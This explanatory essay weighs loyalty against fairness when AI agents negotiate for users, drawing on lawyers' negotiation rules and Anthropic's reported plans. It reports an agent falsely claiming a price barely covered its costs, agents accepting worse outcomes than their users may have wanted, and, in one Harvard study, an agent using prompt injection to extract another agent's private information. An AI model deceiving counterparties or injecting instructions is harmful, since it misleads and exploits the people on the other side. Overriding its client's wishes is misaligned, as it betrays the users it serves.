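A seller's agent is also bargaining for someone else. If it accepts $60 from a buyer who would pay $75, it gives away $15 of its client's money. We wouldn't praise an estate agent for doing that without asking the client. This suggests that a negotiator should get the best deal it honestly can for its client and leave the other side to do the same.

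But clients can want things besides a good price. One Project Deal participant, for example, asked not to come across as a haggler. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) reports that in Project Swap, some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Whether this was considerate or disloyal depends on what those users would have wanted.

The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side, even to help a client. The official commentary adds that negotiators don't ordinarily treat estimates of value, or claims about what a client will accept, as statements of fact. The bread seller's claim that $2.30 was the lowest possible price for the loaf probably falls within this convention. The claim that $1.50 barely covered the flour and time is harder to defend, because it is about costs.

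The rules generally don't require lawyers to volunteer facts that would help the other side, but a half-truth can count as a misrepresentation. By that standard, a seller's agent could generally stay silent about an oil leak, but answering a question about the engine with vague reassurance could be a misrepresentation. An exploitation score, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether an agent followed these rules.

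This approach works best when both sides have competent negotiators. If one user has a much weaker agent, honest pressure from the stronger agent can produce a very one-sided deal, and the weaker agent's user may never notice. Someone who shares Wertheimer's view would want the stronger agent to hold back, while someone who puts loyalty first would want the other user to get a better agent.

Anthropic appears to be working on this problem. According to 凤凰网, which summarises a *Financial Times* report of October 2026, the company has asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while aiming for a fair result. The account comes from two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the report's subject as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party's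 interests.

The company is also reportedly considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. Some suspicion is sensible. 凤凰网 reports that in one of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, an agent used prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message) to try to make the other agent reveal private information.

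Anthropic has explored the idea of a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the document allowed hard bargaining but ruled out false claims about costs, anyone reviewing a complaint could check the agent's messages against it. They would have a way to tell a loyal agent from a dishonest one even if both sold the desk for $75.
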